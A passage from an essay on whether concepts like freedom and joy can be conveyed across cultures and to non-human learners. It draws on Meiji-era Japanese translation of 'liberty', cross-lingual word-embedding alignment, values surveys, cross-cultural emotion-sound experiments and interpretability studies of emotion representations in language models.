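Patterson's theory is that the Greeks came to value freedom by living among slaves, without anyone having to define it for them. In Japan the definitions came first, but people soon had reason to use the word. Cho reports that Fukuzawa's and Nakamura's books were widely read, and that former samurai, farmers and merchants formed groups to argue for political rights. Itagaki Taisuke, a leader of this movement, petitioned for a national assembly in 1874. The government replied that the people were not yet educated enough, and in 1875 it issued a law allowing it to censor political discussion and punish offenders.

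People could learn from these conflicts what a definition of *jiyū* left out. A reader who knew that the word meant acting without restraint now had to decide whether a censored editor had lost *jiyū*, and whether it included the right to vote. The conflicts also gave people a reason to approve of *jiyū*, because it seems less selfish when an official is denying it to you.

Branstetter (2016) discusses an 1877 Japanese translation of Rousseau that scholars now largely dismiss as inaccurate. Ueki Emori, a writer in the Freedom and People's Rights Movement, still drew on it when he worked out his own ideas about the social contract. Japanese readers could argue about an assembly without Rousseau's exact words, much as children learn what "fair" means from quarrels over sharing.

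But the movement fought for a constitution and an assembly, so it gave people more experience of civic freedom than of Mill's freedom to be eccentric. The Japan Times' *Absorbing and transforming the new* (2001) reports that *jiyū* still carries a hint of selfishness from its old meaning. It adds that *ken*, the word chosen for "rights", came from a word for a balance or scale and referred to power and authority. Someone who demanded *ken* might therefore have seemed to be asking for power, rather than claiming something already owed to them, as an English speaker would have understood it.

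Nobody can separate the effects of explanation and practice in this case, because Japan's laws, schools and industries were changing at the same time. Most plausibly, explanation conveyed the core meaning of freedom quickly, while practice did more to settle what it covered and make people value it. But explanation was much easier because Japanese readers already knew what it was like to want something and have a superior forbid it, which a pupil without human culture might not know.

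## Word meanings compared through large collections of text

Fukuzawa and Nakamura left a record of how hard "liberty" was to translate, but nobody did the same for most words. Researchers can still compare how people use a word with how speakers of another language use its translation. They have a program learn an embedding, or list of numbers, for each word from texts in one language, then do the same for the other. The embedding for "freedom" will be close to the one for "liberty", but probably also to the one for "slavery", because people write about freedom and slavery in the same passages.

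The lists of numbers from two languages cannot be compared directly. Each program starts from random numbers, so the third number in an English list does not correspond to the third number in a Russian one. Researchers instead compare a word's neighbours, the words in the same language whose lists are most like its own.

The table shows invented similarities between "freedom" and four neighbours, and between Russian *svoboda* and the translations of those neighbours.

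| Neighbour | Similarity to "freedom" | Similarity to *svoboda* |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| independence | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| slavery | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ease | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.19, mainly because *svoboda* is much closer to ease than "freedom" is. If the last Russian figure were 0.1, the correlation would be 0.93. A low score therefore doesn't show that Russian and English speakers disagree about who is free, since they may just write about freedom in different contexts, such as how well a pupil answers the teacher.

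### A thousand meanings in 41 languages

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) made this comparison for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages from ten families. For each word, they took the 100 nearest neighbours and correlated the word's similarity to them in one language with the equivalent similarities in the other. They repeated this starting from the other language's word and averaged the two results. The embeddings came from Wikipedia, but the main findings also held with embeddings from film subtitles.

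Scores from these text comparisons agree moderately with human judgment. For 201 pairs of Dutch and English words, the scores had a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the translations were. The correlation rose to 0.60 for averages over groups of words, such as animals or body parts, so the scores are more trustworthy for groups than for single words. Comparing two collections of English text gave an average score of 0.53, which is a more realistic maximum than 1.

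| Meaning | Average score across languages |
|---|---|
| Best-matched words for numbers, time and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| food | 0.42 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather | 0.12 |

Among 21 groups of words, "emotions and values" had the seventh-lowest average match between languages. Words for quantity, time and kinship had the highest, and words for the house had the lowest. This ranking probably doesn't show how much each concept depends on culture. Thompson and colleagues point out that the best-matched groups have a tight internal structure. A few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise the words for close relatives, and "five" and "ten" are related in the same way in every language that counts in tens. Feelings have no such system, so their score is weak evidence that people in different societies feel or value different things.

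The scores also reflect accidents of vocabulary. English "beautiful" matches French *beau* poorly, and the nearest neighbours of *beau* include the French words for brother, father and son, presumably because *beau* also appears in *beau-frère* ("brother-in-law") and *beau-père* ("father-in-law"). French speakers distinguish these family terms from beauty, but the program uses only the contexts in which the word appears.

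The scores were higher for languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, so accidents can't explain the whole pattern. The researchers measured cultural similarity with 92 traits that anthropologists had recorded, including how people get their food and whom they marry. Languages spoken closer together also matched better, as did more closely related Indo-European languages. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation between pairs of languages, and cultural similarity was still linked to higher scores after the researchers allowed for the other two.

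The link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body, but for emotion words it was among the weakest and not statistically significant. This may be because the cultural traits compared, such as whether a people farms or herds, reveal little about how that people talks about joy.

Sun, Ahn and colleagues found more of a cultural pattern in *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks* (2020). They aligned the word embeddings of 16 languages using dictionaries that left out 24 emotion words, then measured the distances between translations of those words. When they linked each language to the two with the most similar emotion words, 76% of the links stayed within a cultural area such as East Asia or Western Europe, compared with 59% of links based on grammar. The neighbours of the Chinese word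 for hope were wanting and pity, while those of the Arabic word were love and joy. The 24 words come from the colexification study, and the results resemble its findings, although this method doesn't need one word to cover two concepts.

### Similar clusters, different connections

In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023), Lewis, Cahill and colleagues compared words from across the whole vocabulary, not only words close in meaning. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and 38,500 English essays by native speakers of those languages. The essays came from a test for learners of English and answered questions from a shared set of 28, so the researchers could compare, without translation, what speakers of different languages wrote about the same topics.

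Words formed similar clusters in different languages, but the distances between clusters varied. For example, "earth" and "sun" may be close together in every language, while astronomical words as a group are near religious words in one language and far from them in another. The correlation between languages was on average 0.04 higher within clusters than between clusters for Wikipedia, and 0.06 higher for the essays. The difference is small, but it grew when the researchers divided the vocabulary into more clusters.

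This might encourage a teacher of value concepts. If the same is true of freedom, a foreign pupil would already associate freedom with roughly the right things, such as rights and prisons, but might not see why an English speaker brings it up when talking about cars or guns. Missing such an association would make the pupil sound foreign, but needn't stop them from recognising that a prisoner is unfree.

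Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete meanings, such as food and body parts, match better across languages than abstract ones, such as injustice and democracy. Freedom clearly belongs with the abstract meanings, but joy is a less clear case. The people who rated the words for concreteness were told to call a word concrete if it refers to something we can experience directly through one of the five senses. Joy doesn't meet this definition, although we do experience it directly.

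Thompson and colleagues found no link between concreteness and alignment. Lewis and colleagues attribute their different result to using a larger sample, about 10,000 words, and to comparing distant words as well as close ones. Both results could be right if concrete words keep a steady place in the vocabulary as a whole while their nearest neighbours vary.

### Matching languages without a dictionary

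These comparisons depend on somebody knowing that *svoboda* is the translation of "freedom". A harder test is to match the words of two languages without any dictionary. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did this in four steps:

1. A program learns embeddings for each language separately.
2. It rotates the whole set of English words, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. A second program tries to tell the rotated English words from the Italian ones, and the first adjusts the rotation to make this as hard as possible.
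3. Common words that are each other's closest match become a provisional dictionary. The program then works out the rotation that best fits these pairs.
4. It translates each remaining word as the closest word in the other language, after correcting for words that are close to almost everything.

The method found the right Italian word for 66.2% of English test words, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary. It doesn't need to be told what any word means, and it works when the similarities between words follow a similar pattern in both languages. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, give the example of German *zwei* (two), which should be about as close to *drei* (three) as "two" is to "three", and about as far from *Katze* (cat) as "two" is from "cat".

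The method is much less reliable for other languages. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested it on several more language pairs. They also tried giving the program a crude dictionary of all the words spelled the same in both languages.

| Languages | Correct with no dictionary | Correct with identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
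| English and Spanish | 82% | 83% |
| English and Polish | 47% | 53% |
| English and Hungarian | 45% | 47% |
| English and Turkish | 33% | 39% |
| English and Greek | 0.1% | 43% |
| English and Finnish | 0.1% | 28% |
| English and Estonian | 0% | 31% |
| Estonian and Finnish | 30% | 24% |

The program could match Finnish with Estonian, a close relative, but could match neither with English. Patra, Moniz and colleagues likewise found that the more distantly related two languages are, the more their patterns differ (*Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, 2019).

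But two languages can have something in common even when the program scores zero. With a crude dictionary, it translated more than a quarter of the Finnish test words, so there was a partial match that it had failed to find without one. Vulić and colleagues tested a more reliable method on 15 varied languages, including Basque, Korean and Thai. With no dictionary it failed for 87 of 210 combinations, but with 500 to 1,000 known word pairs it didn't fail completely for any. Better searching also helps. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) raised the accuracy of translation between English and Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai to between 14% and 56%, where earlier methods had often scored zero.

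Other failures matter more for the question of alien minds. Søgaard and colleagues tried to match English with Spanish using texts on different subjects, such as parliamentary debates in one language and medical documents in the other. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, although English and Spanish are among the easiest languages to match. It also fell to zero when the English and Spanish embeddings came from two different learning methods. The writers in both languages were human and had the same concepts, so differences in subject or learning method were enough to keep the program from finding the match.

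### Separately trained models

Newer research examines whether whole models that were trained separately end up with matching representations. It starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on one shared statistical picture of reality as they grow. This is close to Wentworth's claim that different minds learn the same summaries of the world.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched the embeddings that different models produce from English text. They gave their program a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different passages, with no information about which belonged together. The program then had to convert one model's embedding of a new passage into the other model's form, and use the result to pick the other model's embedding of that passage out of 8,192. It succeeded between 82%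 and 100% of the time, depending on the models.

The program needed a lot of data. In one test, its accuracy fell to 1% when it had only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models. It also did much worse with CLIP, a model trained partly on images, where its accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 72% depending on the other model. All these models had learned from human text, so their agreement is again only weak evidence for convergence.

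Agreement between languages is harder to establish. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models that had each learned from a single language. A single rotation of one model's internal numbers was enough to match sentences to their translations in another language 88.7% of the time. Related languages such as English and German matched better than Chinese and Arabic, and models trained on more text matched better. Unlike the dictionary-free methods, this one needed thousands of translated sentences to find the rotation.

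The researchers then tested whether one model could use another's representations. They took the English model's internal numbers for one country, rotated them, and put them into the German model while it completed a sentence about the capital of a different country. In 85% of cases, the German model became more likely to give the first country's capital. Random numbers had this effect about half the time, so the effect is smaller than the 85% suggests. Capitals are also an easy case, because Paris is the capital of France in every language. A similar experiment could show whether a German model given the English representation of "freedom" judges the indebted worker differently.

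Pictures and words seem to match less well. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear transformation, including rotations, lines up existing representations of images with those of text. They trace this to the data and expect larger models to have the same problem. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), however, proves that models trained with one family of methods on different kinds of data will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if the data show the same world and the training examples connect the same states of it.

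The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because photographs and sentences often carry different information. For example, a photograph of a man at a workbench doesn't show whether a debt forces him to work there, so even a very large learner that had only pictures would have little reason to group him with a prisoner.

### A pupil with no word in common

Programs can match words between two languages without a dictionary. If the pupil's society has its own language and a large library, a teacher might therefore be able to translate that language without knowing any of its words. If the language had a word related to its words for wanting, forbidding and prison as "freedom" is related to ours, the program could find it.

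The evidence from Spanish and Finnish suggests that this method would work only if the pupil's people wrote about much the same things as we do. It also suggests that the teacher should begin by pointing at things to agree on words for them, since a few hundred agreed words can make the matching succeed where it would otherwise fail. A pupil with no language would have no texts to match, and would have to learn the concept in some other way.

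Even a successful match could mislead, because the program always returns the closest word, whether or not it means the same thing. If the pupil's people felt no joy, the program might translate "joy" as their word for victory, much as a reader of Freudenthal's radio play might. The mistake would show only in new cases, such as a victory that pleased nobody.

Nobody has tried the method on two societies with no history of contact. Søgaard and colleagues call Wikipedia a "near-parallel corpus" because its editions cover many of the same subjects and editors often translate articles between languages. Today's Japanese texts also follow more than a century of translated works on politics and philosophy. If "freedom" and *jiyū* now have similar neighbours, that is partly because of Fukuzawa and Nakamura. A fairer test would compare old texts, such as those in classical Chinese and Latin, if enough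 survive to give reliable embeddings.

Word frequency also affects the results. Programs learn poor embeddings for rare words, and Thompson and colleagues found lower scores for translations that differed more in frequency. *Liberty*, now a fairly rare word, could therefore match a common foreign word badly even if the two had the same meaning. Researchers who want to compare value words should first check how well equally common words for ordinary things match.

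## Surveys of values and field experiments on joy

Collections of text record what people happen to write about freedom, while in a survey researchers can ask people directly what the word brings to mind and how much they care about freedom. The researchers still have to choose which word to ask about in each language, so a survey starts from a translation, as most of the text comparisons do. In field experiments on emotion, researchers can avoid this by playing people laughs, cries and screams.

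### Good, strong and active

The American psychologist Charles Osgood led a large early survey of word meanings that covered about 30 cultures and more than 20 languages. Osgood, May and Miron (1975) describe the results in *Cross-cultural universals of affective meaning*. Teenage boys rated words on scales between two opposites, such as good and bad or powerful and powerless. The researchers built each language's scales from adjectives they had collected from its speakers, rather than simply translating a set of American scales.

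They then looked for scales with correlated ratings. People who call something nice usually call it good, for example, so those two scales measure nearly the same thing. The same three dimensions appeared in every culture: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (lively or quiet). In studies of this kind, the three typically account for about half the variation in ratings. Evaluation and activity closely resemble valence and activation, which also best predicted how languages group emotion words.

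This is good evidence that people in very different places judge things on the same dimensions, but the ratings leave out most of what a word means. A fair trial and a warm coat could both be rated good, strong and quiet. A pupil who knew the three ratings for freedom would know how people feel about it but still couldn't pick out a free person.

For *Components of Emotional Meaning* (2013), Johnny Fontaine, Klaus Scherer and Cristina Soriano asked people in 27 countries about 24 emotion words in their own languages, including words for joy, happiness, pleasure and contentment. Participants rated how likely each of 142 features is when somebody uses the word for a feeling. The features covered how the person judges the event, what happens in the body, the face and voice, what the person wants to do, and the feeling itself. Four dimensions explained most of the differences between words: valence,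 activation, power (which separates anger from fear) and novelty (which sets surprise apart).

The features include what causes a feeling, which is missing from the colexification data. They could show, for instance, whether people in every country expect good events to cause joy. But the study began with 24 chosen words and their translations, so it could not reveal a feeling missing from that list.

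In *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* (2016), Antonella Delle Fave and colleagues asked 2,799 adults in 12 countries to say in their own words what happiness was. The most common answer about states of mind was inner harmony, and the most common answer about areas of life was family and other relationships. Harmony is a calm state, so these people seem to have been describing something closer to contentment than to joy.

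### Freedom on a map of values

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) summarises answers from 25,863 people in 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and students. They rated how much each of 56 values mattered in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Each value came with a short explanatory phrase, so people were rating the researchers' explanation as well as the word. The list included freedom but not joy, for which the closest items were "pleasure" and "enjoying life".

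Schwartz sorts values into ten types according to the goals behind them. Freedom belongs to self-direction, along with creativity, curiosity, independence and choosing one's own goals. Pleasure and enjoying life belong to hedonism. To test this grouping, Schwartz mapped the values for each of 97 samples. Two values are close on a map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too, and if both relate to the remaining values in similar ways. He then checked whether he could divide each map into regions that matched the ten types.

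Freedom fell in the self-direction region in 84% of samples, and in a neighbouring region in another 5%. Pleasure fell in the hedonism region in 98%. Self-respect fell in its most common region in only 36%, so the method can detect values whose associations vary from place to place.

Schwartz treats a value's position on the map as a sign of its meaning, which is risky. If the same young city dwellers admire both freedom and creativity, the two values will be close together on the map whatever people think freedom is. Two societies could also agree that freedom goes with independence but disagree about whether a man trapped by debt is free.

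The ten types form a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Self-direction is between stimulation, which includes daring and excitement, and universalism, which includes equality and social justice. Security, conformity and tradition are opposite self-direction. This opposition appeared in 96 of the 97 samples. The exact order was less stable. Schwartz counted the swaps between neighbouring types needed to restore the predicted order, and the median was 1.7. All ten types had separate regions in only 29% of samples, usually because neighbouring types had merged.

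*Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012), a later analysis that combined 318 studies, found larger exceptions. It identified eight clusters of countries, two of which did not fit the circle, including one made up of surveys in Eastern Europe. In both, the values lay along a single line. Self-direction was on the same side as power, achievement and pleasure, while concern for others was on the opposite side with conformity and tradition. A Japanese reader of the 1860s might have grouped them the same way, because *jiyū* suggested wilfulness to such a reader.

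### How highly people rank it

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compares how nations rank the ten types of values. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, self-direction tied for second on average, behind benevolence, which includes honesty and helpfulness. It also came second among teachers in 56 nations and students in 54. Hedonism was seventh in all three comparisons.

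In all the black African samples, and among students in Fiji and the Philippines, conformity ranked first and self-direction was unusually low. Some of these answers are unreliable. Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that rating abstract values on a numerical scale doesn't suit everyone, and in samples from Fiji, Nigeria, Uganda and a few other places, the answers didn't clearly separate several of the value types. But the ranking was similar in all the African samples, so it is unlikely to be just noise.

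People may understand freedom and still rank it low. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that people tend to adjust their values to their circumstances. Those whose jobs let them make choices come to value self-direction more, while hardship makes people value security. He also describes a survey of more than 35,000 Europeans on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who cared more about tradition and conformity agreed less, though they presumably understood what "free" meant.

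### The same value, different examples

People can also rate freedom equally highly but mean different things by it. Psychologists call a concrete example of a value an instantiation. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, mention that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less strongly. The Turks who valued equality most were, if anything, slightly less likely to support equality between the sexes.

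In their first study, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and Britain, most of them students, to describe situations in which a given value was important. The study covered 23 values, with about 35 people answering for each value in each country. For pleasure, at least half of the respondents in both Brazil and Britain mentioned time with friends, and at least half mentioned time with family. For freedom, no example came up that often in any of the three countries.

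Pleasure, the item closest to joy, had the same typical examples in Brazil and Britain, whereas freedom had no typical example even within one country. The Indian answers are hard to compare because most of these participants were writing in a second language and, for every value, fewer than half of them gave even the most common example. Hanel and colleagues suggest that people rarely discuss their values, and that students who debated freedom would come to understand it more similarly. The political conflicts of the 1870s may have had this effect on Japanese readers.

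The second study reversed the task: another 677 students in Brazil and Britain read short examples and chose from a list of six values the one that suited each best. The British students chose the intended value more often than any other, by a clear margin, for 110 of 137 examples, and the Brazilians did so for 94 of 138. The British did so for all six examples of freedom and the Brazilians for four. Both groups did so for five examples of pleasure.

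Only five examples divided the two countries sharply, and two of those involved freedom.

| Example | Brazilian choices | British choices |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | Pleasure 84%, freedom 13% | Pleasure 25%, freedom 75% |
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | Self-discipline 84%, freedom 1% | Self-discipline 13%, freedom 83% |

The first difference may be minor. Participants could choose only one value, so a Brazilian who linked travel with pleasure wasn't denying that travellers are free. The second is harder to dismiss, because almost no Brazilians chose freedom. Their choice may reflect the self-discipline it takes to ignore the crowd, but ignoring the crowd is also close to the freedom that Mill cared about and that Nakamura struggled to convey. Neither example involves anyone being locked up or forbidden to act, so the results are consistent with the groups sharing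 a core concept of freedom and differing at its edges. Two groups of students can't establish that, however.

### Laughter in Namibia

People from different cultures can understand each other's laughter. In *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2010) tested English listeners and the Himba, cattle herders in north-western Namibia who had little contact with Western culture. Each listener heard a story about an emotional event, then two sounds, and chose the sound that fitted the story. For example, after a story about someone very scared by a dangerous animal, the listener might choose between a scream and a sigh. Someone who guessed would be right half the time. Both groups heard sounds made by their own people and by the other group.

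Each group recognised the other's sounds for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and joy. People recognised the sounds for most other positive emotions, such as achievement and sensual pleasure, only when they came from their own group. The sound for joy was laughter, which covers only part of the concept. An old man may feel joy at a song from his youth without laughing, and people sometimes laugh because they are nervous.

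The experiment also faced the problem that Hanel and colleagues studied. According to a textbook chapter, *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, English and Himba listeners heard different stories about achievement. The researchers evidently thought the two groups would not count the same event as an achievement.

A follow-up, *Are positive vocalizations perceived as communicating happiness across cultural boundaries?*, tested whether listeners at least hear the other positive sounds as pleasant. English and Himba participants matched sounds with faces. Both groups paired laughter with a smile, but for each of the sounds of achievement, pleasure and relief, at least one group did not. This could mean that the sounds don't seem pleasant to outsiders, or that people don't associate those feelings with smiling.

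### Letting listeners choose their own words

Listeners in Sauter's experiment knew from the story which feeling to look for. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) removed that help in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*. They played sounds made by English speakers to 24 Himba and 24 Americans and asked them to name the feeling in their own words, with a translator for the Himba. The sounds expressed nine emotions, including amusement (laughter), triumph ("woohoo"), relief (a sigh) and anger (a growl).

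| Measure | Americans | Himba |
|---|---|---|
| Called laughter amusement, happiness or something similar | 69% | 79% |
| Gave an answer that fitted the sound's valence | 75% | 50% |
| Gave an answer that fitted its activation | 73% | 37% |
| Described an action, situation or bodily state | 12% | 69% |

The Himba named laughter at least as well as the Americans did. They often labeled screams as fear, but they used that word for many other sounds too. For the other seven emotions, they gave the expected answer less than 5% of the time.

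Gendron and colleagues conclude that listeners everywhere can hear whether a sound is pleasant or unpleasant, but that finer distinctions depend on culture. The 50% score for valence is weak evidence for the first claim, because four of the nine emotions were unpleasant and a listener who called every sound frightening would have scored 44%. The results for individual sounds are stronger evidence, because the Himba were as likely as the Americans to hear triumph as positive and anger as negative.

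The experimenters wanted the Himba to name a feeling, but they often said "scream" or something similar first. A listener who says "someone is laughing" may still know that the person is amused. When prompted, the Himba mentioned a mental state about 71% of the time, not far below the Americans' 83%, so this habit can't explain the whole difference. But *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, a study of listeners in Portugal and Guinea-Bissau, points out that language, schooling and social status might also have affected the results.

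### The dispute over the stories

Gendron and colleagues then repeated the story task with 37 other Himba, varying how the wrong sound differed from the right one. For a story about anger, for example, the wrong sound could express fear, which is also unpleasant and agitated, or triumph, which is agitated but pleasant. The Himba did better than chance only when the two sounds were alike in activation (how agitated they were) but differed in valence (how pleasant they were), and even then they were right just 61% of the time.

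That result is fragile. The researchers tested four conditions, and if the Himba had been guessing throughout, the chance of at least one looking significant would have been nearly one in five. The Himba also did no better than chance when the two sounds differed in both valence and activation, although valence should have helped them there too. Gendron and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that the difference in activation may have distracted the Himba.

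Sauter and her colleagues replied in *Emotional vocalizations are recognized across cultures regardless of the valence of distractors* (2015). They reanalysed their own data and found that valence did not explain the Himba's success. They also argued that Gendron's team had obscured the agreement by including triumph, pleasure and relief, which Sauter's results suggested were specific to a culture. Finally, they thought the new experiment lacked an important check from their own study, in which listeners heard each story as often as they needed until they could explain the intended feeling in their own words.

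Gendron and two colleagues answered that leaving out the positive emotions did not change the pattern in their data. They also objected that the check might have taught Western categories to the Himba before the test began. They argued that a category people have to learn first probably isn't very universal.

This is a reasonable objection to a claim about universality, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants to convey a concept. If hearing a short story a few times taught a Himba listener the category, and the listener then recognised sounds made by foreigners, the teaching worked. But both teacher and listener were human, and the listener had probably felt anger and fear before.

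Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2018), in *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task*, tested how much the story task helps. They chose six emotion categories that have no English name and aren't thought to be universal, and invented a sound for each. American, Chinese and Hadza participants (the Hadza are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania) all matched the sounds to stories better than chance. The participants couldn't have already known the invented sounds, so success at this kind of task can't by itself show that an expression is universal. Listeners may instead succeed by ruling out the less suitable sound, or by working out how a person in the story would plausibly sound.

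The choice of task also affects the evidence that positive emotions aren't recognised across cultures. Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, had Swedish listeners judge sounds made by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. For a positive sound, the listeners chose among positive emotions only, so hearing that it was pleasant wasn't enough to identify the emotion. They still recognised several positive emotions.

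| Study | Listeners | Task | Positive sounds recognised across cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauter and colleagues | Himba and English | Match a sound to a story, after explaining the story | Mainly laughter |
| Gendron and colleagues, first study | Himba | Name the feeling freely | Laughter; triumph only as something positive |
| Gendron and colleagues, second study | Himba | Match a sound to a story, without explaining it | Too few trials to tell |
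| Laukka and colleagues | Swedish | Choose from a list of positive emotions | Several |

The Swedes had a list of names to choose from, and had probably heard a lot of foreign film and television, which the Himba had not. A review of 37 studies, *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2020), partly supports both sides. People recognised many positive and negative emotions in foreign voices more often than chance, but did better with voices from their own culture. Laughter is the one positive sound that the Himba recognised in both Sauter's experiment and Gendron's free naming task.

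### Testing the concept itself

These experiments test whether a signal of a feeling crosses cultures, not whether the concept does. A Himba listener who can't interpret an English sigh may still know what relief is. Conversely, a program could be trained to tell laughs from growls by their pitch and rhythm without learning what amuses people.

Some of these signals work quickly. Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Speak or shout?* that Chinese and Arab listeners needed about 0.4 seconds of a sound such as a laugh or a shout to settle on an emotion. They needed almost twice as long to judge it from the tone of someone speaking their own language. A teacher could therefore use laughter to draw a human pupil's attention to amusement, but would still have to explain why a joke is funny and why the birth of a child brings joy without being funny.

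Surveys have the opposite weakness. People who rate freedom are using the concept, but they are responding to the word a translator picked. Schwartz had other translators translate nearly all the questionnaires back into the original language, which catches many mistakes but not all. If a language's word for freedom suggests selfishness, a low rating may express disapproval of selfish people.

A better test would describe situations to people. Sauter's check on the stories came closer to this than the test with sounds did, because listeners heard what had happened to someone and had to explain how that person felt. The number of times they needed to hear each story could indicate how easy each feeling is to convey.

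Freedom has no characteristic sound or facial expression, so researchers would have to test it with stories alone. They could describe a few free and unfree people, without using any word for freedom, and ask listeners to sort new cases the same way. New cases could include a captive, a worker in debt and a woman who keeps quiet because she fears her neighbours. If Himba and English listeners agreed about the captive and disagreed about the other two, that would be much better evidence of a shared core than similar ratings of a translated word.

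## Joy and other value concepts inside language models

An experimenter can only infer a person's concept of joy from what the person says and does. With a language model, researchers can also read the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and alter them to see how the answer changes. This lets them check whether the model treats a homecoming, a won match and an old song as examples of the same concept.

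### How to find a concept

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer adjusts a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers look for joy by averaging the activations for texts about joy and subtracting the average for texts about many different emotions. The result is a direction for joy.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If stories about joy average (6, 8), stories about fear (1, 8) and stories about anger (2, 8), then the overall average is (3, 8). Subtracting it from the average for joy gives the direction for joy, (3, 0). The 8, which might reflect that all the texts are stories, cancels out because it is the same for every emotion.

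Researchers then measure how strongly the direction is active when the model processes new texts. A direction could pass this test without affecting what the model writes, so they also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers chose 171 English words for emotions and had Claude write 1,200 short stories about each. They removed the main patterns of activity in the model that appeared in emotionally neutral conversations. The method can't reveal an emotion that is missing from the English list, and the content of the stories came from Claude itself.

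### Words and situations

Keeman objected that a circuit that seems to detect an emotion may detect only words for it. One precaution is to leave such words out of the texts, as *Do LLMs “Feel”?* does. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested their directions on messages that describe a situation without naming the emotion. A parent's message about a daughter's first steps activated the "happy" direction, and one about an eviction notice activated the "desperate" direction.

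Their more convincing tests changed only a word or a number. In two versions of one test, a person married for ten years says that things have been either really good or really hard lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" direction was more active during the description of the party when the marriage was going well, so the model doesn't seem to treat joy as just a kind of reunion.

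In another test, a person says they feel great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers, although the speaker wasn't frightened. So the model doesn't rely entirely on what people say they feel, which had seemed a likely source of error for a learner without feelings. But the model learned from human writing, which is full of explanations of why an overdose is frightening, and such a learner might not have them.

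### Valence and arousal again

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for the axes along which the 171 directions differ most. The first axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Pleasantness and arousal were also the two dimensions that best predicted how languages group emotion words. The researchers were not surprised, since they expected even a simple embedding of the emotion words might show a similar structure.

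Other researchers have found these axes in models that anyone can download. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended this work to six Gemma 2 models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, each with stories written by both models.

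| Study | Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell, first study | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell, second study | Six Gemma 2 models | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Up to 0.76 | Up to 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Up to 0.83 | Up to 0.41 |

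The result for valence is solid, but the result for arousal depends on the materials. Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations with arousal above 0.4 using stories written by Gemma, but no higher than 0.21 using stories written by Apertus. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated in the first study, partly because the median correlation fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27 emotions.

The axes may also be too simple. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B represent feelings in a slightly curved arrangement. Neutral feelings lie at the bottom of a V, and pleasant and unpleasant ones rise on either side, because strong feelings of both kinds tend to be high in arousal. Psychologists have described the same shape in human ratings of feelings.

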